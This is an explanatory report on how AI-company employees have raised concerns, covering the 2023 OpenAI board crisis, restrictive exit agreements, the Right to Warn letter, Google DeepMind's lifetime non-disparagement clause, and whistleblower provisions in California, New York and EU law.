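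It is harder to say whether a fuller explanation would have changed many minds. Sutskever's memo was long, but parts of it were poorly supported. Under questioning, he accepted that he had relied heavily on what Murati told him and had not spoken to several people he named as witnesses. One allegation concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he said he had later realised that he did not know whether Altman had opposed the review. If the board had published the memo, Altman's supporters could have attacked these weak points. Publication would also have exposed Murati, who was then running the company. Still, some employees might have hesitated if they had known that the chief scientist and the chief technology officer both thought Altman deceptive.

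Employees also had a more immediate financial reason to sign. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in a sale that April. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. The risk was public before anyone signed, since Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI’s US$86bil share sale in jeopardy after CEO’s firing* (2023) relayed a report of it on Sunday. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

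The share sale gave employees a reason to prefer Altman's return to every other outcome, but not a reason to leave for Microsoft, because they would have lost the sale that way too. An employee who cared mainly about her shares would sign the letter and hope she never had to act on it, which matches what some employees later told Business Insider. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

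Some people also felt pressure from colleagues, as Business Insider's sources described. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. In May 2024 Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision, but the fear is plausible because once 747 of 770 people had signed, it was easy to work out who had not. Anyone still undecided late on Monday had to consider how Altman would treat those 23 people if he returned.

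These motives are difficult to separate because nearly everyone signed, leaving too few non-signers for a useful comparison by, for instance, length of service or the number of shares they could sell. The available accounts come from people who chose to talk to reporters or whom lawyers called to testify. Loyalty best explains the earliest signatures, and pressure best explains the last ones. The large group in between probably signed mainly because of the board's silence and the share sale, which gave even employees with no strong opinion of Altman a reason to sign.

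### What the letter contributed

The employees were one of several groups trying to bring Altman back. Investors were considering a lawsuit, and Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI backer, publicly called on Shear to quit. Customers had begun to approach OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere. The board had been negotiating Altman's return before anyone signed the letter, so the idea did not originate with the letter.

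None of these outsiders could vote the directors out. Fortune noted that the venture capital firms had limited leverage over the company and no control, and a lawsuit would have taken months or years. Microsoft could offer jobs, but that would have hurt OpenAI only if people accepted them. Only the employees could empty the company within days, an outcome Sutskever said he wanted to prevent. The letter and Microsoft's offer therefore depended on each other. The offer meant that employees would not have to scatter among several companies, and the board might have hoped that only a few dozen people would follow Altman if so many had not signed the letter.

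The letter probably decided the outcome, or at least how quickly it came. But conditions were unusual, because the signatories wanted the same thing as the investors, their demand served their own financial interest, and Microsoft had offered to employ them all. Google's employees had none of these advantages when they petitioned over Project Maven.

It also changed the kind of oversight Altman worked under. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked the old ones' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice. The signatories had asked for a more competent board and did not mention safety expertise when they suggested Taylor and Hurd.

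### The directors' later accounts

The board's reasons emerged slowly, too late to influence anyone who signed the letter. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described psychological abuse by Altman and had given the board screenshots to support their account.

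At the 2026 trial, the jury saw video testimony from Toner and McCauley. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them. Altman rejected this testimony and called himself honest.

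Four people who had worked closely with Altman therefore gave broadly similar accounts under oath. Some of their agreement comes from shared evidence, because Murati was Sutskever's main source and Sutskever was one of the directors' main sources. Toner and McCauley also had their own reputations to defend. Sutskever had more reason to be reticent, because so much of his wealth depended on OpenAI. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether Altman had been honest.

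Sutskever's one criticism of the board was that the process that led to the dismissal was rushed, which he put down to the directors' inexperience. They had prepared a case against Altman in secret because they feared he would block them if he found out. The secrecy allowed them to act, but it also meant that by 17 November they had consulted hardly any of the people whose cooperation they would need the next day.

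### The former employees' letter

On Tuesday 21 November, during the settlement talks, Musk shared a different letter on X. The writers addressed it to OpenAI's board and described themselves as former employees who had left during a period of turmoil and had kept silent for fear of the consequences. They accused Altman and Brockman of a pattern of deceit and manipulation. One of their more specific allegations was that Altman had turned research teams against one another by making conflicting promises about how much computing power each would get.

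They asked the board to extend an investigation that Shear had promised into that week's events to cover Altman's conduct since August 2018, when OpenAI was moving away from a purely nonprofit structure. They also asked the board to invite private statements from people who had resigned, gone on medical leave or lost their jobs since then, and to protect their identities. They did not ask for anyone's dismissal.

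The letter had no visible effect. The board that received it agreed that same night to a settlement in which three of its four members left. Those directors had already concluded that Altman was not candid, so the claim was not new to them. Employees might have found it more informative, but the writers were anonymous and no organiser had vouched for them. Musk was also an awkward messenger, because he had founded xAI that year to compete with OpenAI.

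The 747 employees could force a decision by threatening to quit, without proving anything about Altman's conduct. The former employees had no work to withdraw, so they needed names, documents or other evidence that a reader could check to persuade anyone. The allegation about conflicting promises resembles what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath about how Altman managed people, but no one outside the company could have known that in November 2023.

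## Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a contract that banned them from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the ban within a week. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking all the leading AI companies to let their staff speak publicly about risk. More than two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain found a lifetime ban in their contracts.

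### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI gave its employees units that entitled them to part of its future profits. Staff called these units equity, and they vested gradually. Employees who left had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep even the units that had already vested.

A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the employment. American employers often ask departing employees for one and usually offer severance money in return, so someone who refuses misses the severance but keeps what she has already earned. OpenAI's agreement put earned pay at risk, and it also included a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement clause with no end date. According to the Vox report, as quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2024), people could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign or broke the terms after signing.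 Someone who had signed could therefore never criticise OpenAI without risking her equity.

On 22 May Vox published the documents behind its story. In two cases it reviewed, OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to accept a long and complicated set of documents. Other documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave the company broad powers over the units, including the power to decide who could sell them in a tender offer. A former employee excluded from those sales would have almost no way to turn her units into money, even if OpenAI never cancelled them.

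The terms stayed secret because the agreement barred signers from disclosing that it existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that even acknowledging the non-disclosure agreement violated it. Employees who signed when they left could not warn job applicants or former colleagues, compare terms with one another, or bargain together.

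The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to interpret silence. When researchers leave a company without complaining, that is normally weak evidence that they were content. At OpenAI it showed very little, because they might have signed away the right to complain, and nobody who had signed could say so. William Saunders, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. *OpenAI Exodus*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, treats that answer as a hint in itself. Saunders later signed the June letter under his own name.

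### Kokotajlo, Leike and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the non-disparagement clause, though his non-disclosure agreement still applied. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that the equity he gave up was 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million.

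Kokotajlo was one of the few former employees who could safely have described the offer OpenAI made to departing staff, because he had turned it down. He was also more believable because he had given up so much by refusing.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, both resigned in the middle of May. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a series of posts on X on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of what the company had secured by 2023. Altman agreed in reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

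Vox published its first report on OpenAI's exit agreements the same day a senior researcher publicly criticised the company. The report explained why so few others had done so.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the documents, and said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. His signature on the equity documents made that last claim harder to believe but does not disprove it, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

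OpenAI's assurance that it had never used the provision was also less reassuring than it sounds, because the company would have needed to cancel units only if people had refused to sign or had spoken out after signing. If the threat kept nearly everyone quiet, OpenAI would never have needed to carry it out.

By 23 May OpenAI was sending former employees a memo saying that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. According to that wording, Kokotajlo kept his equity. The release from non-disparagement covered agreements that bound only the employee, not mutual ones in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving.

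Some observers doubted that everyone had received the memo. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that anyone OpenAI had left off the list could still not say so. Altman gave a broader assurance on 1 August, writing that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity.

OpenAI backed down before anyone had published an open letter about the agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents were probably the main reasons. The timing probably helped too, since Leike's resignation had already drawn attention to how OpenAI treated its safety staff. The company also had a commercial reason to act quickly, because recruits would value its equity less if they thought it could take the equity back.

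### Who signed the June letter

The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), had 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were from Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) also listed Anthropic among the companies represented, but the only link was Nanda's earlier job there.

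Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. The five named OpenAI signatories, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, had all left the company. Nanda was the only named signatory who still worked for one of the companies the letter addressed.

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter were too few to threaten a company's business the way OpenAI's staff had in November 2023, so they relied on what they knew and on the reputation of their supporters. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

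### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories began with risks that AI companies and governments had acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They thought these risks could be managed with help from scientists, policymakers and the public. But the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate structures would change that. They had some grounds for doubt, since the previous November a nonprofit board with full legal control of OpenAI had been unable to uphold its decision to fire Sam Altman.

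AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The signatories wrote in June 2024 that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments could supervise the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone outside the companies.

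The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower law could not solve the problem, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. Unlike an accountant who reports fraud, a researcher who thinks a company has tested a model too hastily may be unable to point to a law the company has broken, even if the danger is much greater.

The letter's argument is strongest on what employees know and weaker on how reliably they can substitute for regulators. A researcher may know one system well but know nothing about the safeguards another team has built around it. She may also hold shares that would lose value if the public took her warning seriously. The letter's four principles were mostly about letting other people hear and judge employees' concerns, and the signatories did not claim that employees were always right.

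### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce an agreement that prohibits criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The wording matches what had just become public about OpenAI, and "hindering" is broad enough to cover excluding a critic from a tender offer as well as cancelling her units. The principle covers only risk-related criticism, so a company could still forbid a former employee from calling its managers incompetent.

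Under the letter's second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An ordinary company hotline would probably fall short, because an employee would have to trust a manager's promise not to trace her report. A verifiable system would let her check that nobody could identify her. She also needs recipients other than the board, since it may have approved the decision that worries her.

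The third principle asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about the technology with the public, the company's board, regulators or an independent organization. The signatories accepted that trade secrets and other intellectual property needed appropriate protection. This is the hardest of the four commitments to test, because a company can officially permit criticism while its managers quietly pass over critics for promotion.

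Under the letter's fourth principle, which went furthest, companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public, but should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

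The condition gave companies a reason to adopt the second principle, because an employer with a good reporting process would hear most concerns before the newspapers did. But the signatories didn't specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Suppose a researcher reports that a model can help people make a biological weapon, and the company's board replies after a month that the safeguards are sufficient. The board would say the process had worked, but the researcher might disagree, and under the fourth principle the company's right to dismiss her would depend on who was correct.

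### Replies and the case for confidentiality

Neither OpenAI nor Google publicly accepted or rejected the principles at the time. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only the week before, and that many of its members were OpenAI directors. The committee was therefore poorly suited to be the independent recipient of concerns that the signatories had in mind. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

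Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that OpenAI said it had reversed its exit policy, but described the policy as a sign of how far companies with large profits at stake would go to prevent scrutiny.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets, and those reasons apply most strongly to the fourth principle. A rival could copy a training method from a leaked document. More seriously, test results showing that a model gives dangerous help may also show an attacker which requests get past its safeguards, so an employee trying to warn the public could make an accident or an attack more likely. She cannot take the information back if she later finds that she misread it.

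To limit disclosure, the signatories accepted protection for trade secrets, asked employees to reveal no more than necessary, and wanted concerns to go through an adequate confidential process first where one existed. In many cases, these limits are enough to protect confidential information. For example, an employee doesn't have to publish the test questions to say that a company released a model after it failed an internal safety test.

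When publishing the evidence would itself be dangerous, an outside expert could examine it in private, so the independent organisation in the second principle matters more to the proposal than its brief mention suggests. Without such a body, the choice is between trusting the company and trusting the employee's judgement about what is safe to publish. People who think leaks are the larger danger will find the fourth principle reckless, while those who think companies are likely to hide serious risks will see it as a necessary last resort.

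### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Another group of critics, possibly overlapping with the first, turned to existing law. In July 2024 The Washington Post published a letter that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The whistleblowers did not give their names publicly.

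A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law, and it specifically mentions confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that the company's contracts required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial awards that Congress created for people whose tips lead to penalties. They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each unlawful one, and make it inform past and present employees of their rights.

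For this purpose, it did not matter whether OpenAI had ever enforced the terms. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower awards, even though the SEC knew of no one the wording had deterred. Altman's main defence in May 2024, that OpenAI had never used the equity provision, would therefore have carried little weight.

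OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. No penalty or settlement has become public. The SEC rarely confirms whether it is investigating, so the lack of a public result doesn't mean it judged the contracts lawful.

Even a successful complaint would have given the June signatories only part of what they wanted. The rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, such as misleading investors about a product's safety, but not a researcher who tells a newspaper that a model is dangerous. A fine the size of Monolith's would have been trivial for OpenAI, but an order to write to every former employee might have settled the doubts about who had been released.

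### What the companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had largely met it in May 2024, before the signatories published it. Anthropic followed that summer. In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that Anthropic's severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement terms, as had some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and would not enforce the old ones against people raising safety concerns. Former staff were also free to say that they had signed. In October Anthropic wrote a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic can amend that policy, so it gives former employees less certainty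 than a contract would.

According to McCandlish, Anthropic began the removal three days before the letter appeared. Public anger over OpenAI's agreements therefore explains the change at Anthropic, too, better than the letter does.

Meta has taken the opposite course in at least one case. In March 2025 it obtained an emergency order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had written a critical memoir, from an arbitrator, a private judge provided for in the parties' contract. The order temporarily stopped her from promoting the book, based on a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The book was mostly about Facebook's conduct and its leaders, not AI risk, so the case would fall partly outside the first principle, but it shows that a company may enforce such a clause years after someone leaves. xAI is not known to have made a comparable public commitment.

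Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. This meets part of the letter's second principle, but the law does not require a channel to an independent organisation, which the signatories also wanted. No major company is known to have adopted a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with all three of the letter's intended recipients, namely the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

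The third principle is harder to assess from outside. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in 2026 over the dangers of AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. These resignations suggest that people who leave feel freer to speak than they did before May 2024, but are weaker evidence about people who stay. On the fourth principle, none of these companies is known to have promised to tolerate public release of confidential information under any conditions.

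### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two people from Google signed the June 2024 letter, and the company did not publicly respond to its demands. Google's record on the letter's first principle became clear only on 21 October 2026, when two former researchers disclosed the agreements they had signed.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had resigned over Google's military work. She told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues were afraid of retaliation. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause on X. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, the year OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned such terms. Kirsch said that it forbade "any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. In another post,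 which Paul quotes in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (2026), he wrote that their contracts made employees scared to speak about AI safety as well as warfare.

Kirsch said he had first raised the clause internally, in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing had changed. After he and Liguori went public, British staff checked their own contracts and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". A Google executive replied there on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left.

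The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. A spokesperson told the paper that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new employees, removing the part of the clause that continued after they left. Staff wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

Under Google's concession, new recruits may criticise the company after they leave, but not while they work there. Staff on older contracts still have the full lifetime clause in writing, though an executive has promised that Google will not use it after they leave. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that the number of people affected is unknown. The concession falls short of the letter's first principle, which would require Google to stop making agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, including by current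 employees.

The timing suggests that publicity led to the 30 October promise. Kirsch's private complaint had achieved nothing in September, and the executive was responding to a discussion that the two disclosures had started. It is less clear that publicity led to the change for new recruits, because "recently" could mean before 21 October, in which case Google may already have been revising its contracts.

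Liguori told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that after some research she had found no other frontier AI company with such a restrictive clause. That is plausible given the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but other companies' contracts are mostly private, so she could have compared only those she could find.

### Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act

British law already cancels part of the clause. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void in so far as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This holds even though Google's clause contained no exception for such disclosures. The clause still applies to any criticism that the Act does not protect.

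To qualify, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures. These include a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to someone's health or safety. A DeepMind engineer who revealed that the company had concealed a dangerous fault in a medical product would have a good case. An engineer who said that Google should not sell AI to armed forces would mainly be expressing an opinion, so section 43J probably would not help her.

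It is unclear whether the Act protects warnings about future AI systems. It covers dangers that are "likely" to arise, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as probable, not merely possible. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% may think it reckless to continue, but she would struggle to call the catastrophe probable. She might have a stronger case if she reported a present failure, such as the company skipping a safety test required by law. The signatories of the June 2024 letter described the same gap in whistleblower law.

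The Act also sets conditions on going to the press. A worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. In most cases she must also have told her employer or an official regulator first, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence if she did. This order of disclosure resembles the one in the fourth principle. Under the Act, an employment tribunal decides afterwards whether she was entitled to speak.

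Because of that uncertainty, an employer can benefit somewhat from a clause that a court might not uphold. One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Nobody outside Google can confirm the motive, but the clause has the same effect either way. An employee who wants to criticise the company has to work out whether her remarks qualify under the Act, and a wrong guess could mean a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world.

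The promise not to enforce the clause reduces this risk but does not remove it. English courts will sometimes hold a company to such a promise if people have relied on it, but a former employee would have to prove what the executive said and who the promise covered. With a written amendment, she would not have to prove either. Steinhorn reported on 1 December 2026 that Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. Her newsletter is sympathetic to a union campaign at DeepMind, and it includes no confirmation from the company.

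## Staff letters on AI bills and the whistleblower laws

Two Right to Warn signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, soon took their concerns to the California legislature, which could pass laws binding every large developer. They wrote in support of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024.

The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later replaced this one, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess it for catastrophic risks before release. Outside auditors would have checked their work. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent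 threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also had a whistleblower clause. It would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing an employee for reporting a breach of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner.

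### OpenAI's opposition and the former employees' reply

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. In the letter, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He did not mention the whistleblower clause.

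Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that it could override California's law if it ever did. They called the fear of an exodus contrived, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Their best argument was that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have made companies show the public that they were keeping those promises.

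Saunders and Kokotajlo also drew on what they had seen at OpenAI, alleging that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Legislators could not easily check the first claim, but if it was true, it supported the case for making companies publish their safety procedures and protecting staff who report breaches. The two had a weaker answer to Kwon's point about expertise, because a new state board would have had to compete with federal agencies for the same few specialists.

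The two men were willing to accept less than the Right to Warn letter had asked for. They praised SB 1047 for protecting disclosures only to government officials, whereas the fourth principle of the earlier letter would have protected some disclosures to the public.

### The September letter and the veto

A much larger group of employees wrote on 9 September, when both houses had passed the bill and Newsom had three weeks to decide. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120. They were current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and included Jan Leike, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google.

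The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to implement reasonable safeguards. This was useful evidence because they knew how such testing worked. It was most persuasive from staff whose employers opposed the bill. Employees of Anthropic and xAI could sign without contradicting their leaders, since Anthropic had concluded that SB 1047 was probably beneficial on balance and Elon Musk supported it. The San Francisco Standard, as cited by Tech.co, counted 37 signatories at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

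Those 15 signatures from OpenAI were far fewer than the 747 on the letter for Altman's return ten months earlier. In September 2024 the company opposed what the signatories wanted, and they had no share sale to protect by signing.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, because it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

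Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, since he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He also did not claim that testing was impractical. The employees had therefore answered an objection he did not rely on, at least in public. He also faced heavy pressure from elsewhere. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* counted 165 opponents on the industry side, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill too.

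### How SB 53 became narrower

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. In June 2025 they recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties who report problems. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill mainly required companies to publish their safety practices. The version that a committee considered that July protected contractors as well as employees.

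Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments to SB 53 removed most of these people from the provision on reporting dangers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against their employers. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had been involved.

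| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage | A specific and substantial danger from a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
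| Officials who could receive the report | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General or a federal authority | Attorney General or a federal authority |

The final text lowered the threshold for casualties but required them to result from a single incident. The July version had also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct."

### What SB 53 protects

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties. Because the whistleblower rules are part of California's Labor Code, they do not protect Google DeepMind researchers who work under British contracts.

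SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports a danger that breaks no law. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to injury or loss, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read the definition of a covered employee broadly, to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of a safety team. Contractors are excluded under either reading.

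The danger must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. This part of the law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about a lawful military use of a model could not rely on it.

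A covered employee may report a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material risk" if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The San Francisco Public Press reported that harm must already have occurred, apparently because most of the listed critical safety incidents involve past harm. But that list defines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

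A covered employee may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports each quarter with its directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. OpenAI's directors would therefore hear of concerns that managers might otherwise have withheld. But the company may still try to work out who made a report, which is easier if only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

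Any employee, whether or not SB 53's whistleblower protections cover them, may report a breach of the law under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older provision that applies in every industry. SB 53 expanded what they can report by placing new legal duties on AI companies. For example, a marketing employee who learns that her employer has lied about its safety measures can now report that to the attorney general.

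A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court may also award her legal fees. These remedies could matter more to a large company than the state penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework.

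### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law to protect employees who report AI risks. That law protects people who report activities by their employer that they reasonably believe pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or ...". It includes contractors and has no threshold of 50 casualties, so it protects more people than SB 53 does from punishment for reporting a lawful but dangerous practice. It covers reports to a supervisor or public body, but not to the press.

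Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former workers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, protection for relatives would be valuable in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI.

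The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But she must be disclosing a breach of EU law. A dangerous practice that the AI Act permits would not be enough, so New York's law is broader on this point.

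### Testimony to Congress and the federal bill

On 17 September 2024, while Newsom was considering SB 1047, four people who had held senior positions at AI and technology companies testified at a Senate Judiciary hearing. Saunders told the senators how OpenAI's exit agreements had kept departing employees silent. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, described a potential whistleblower as a person alone against a rich company whose lawyers were waiting for any mistake. The other two witnesses were Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Harris predicted, a year before the late amendments to SB 53, that lobbyists would weaken AI bills at the last minute by replacing "shall" with "may".

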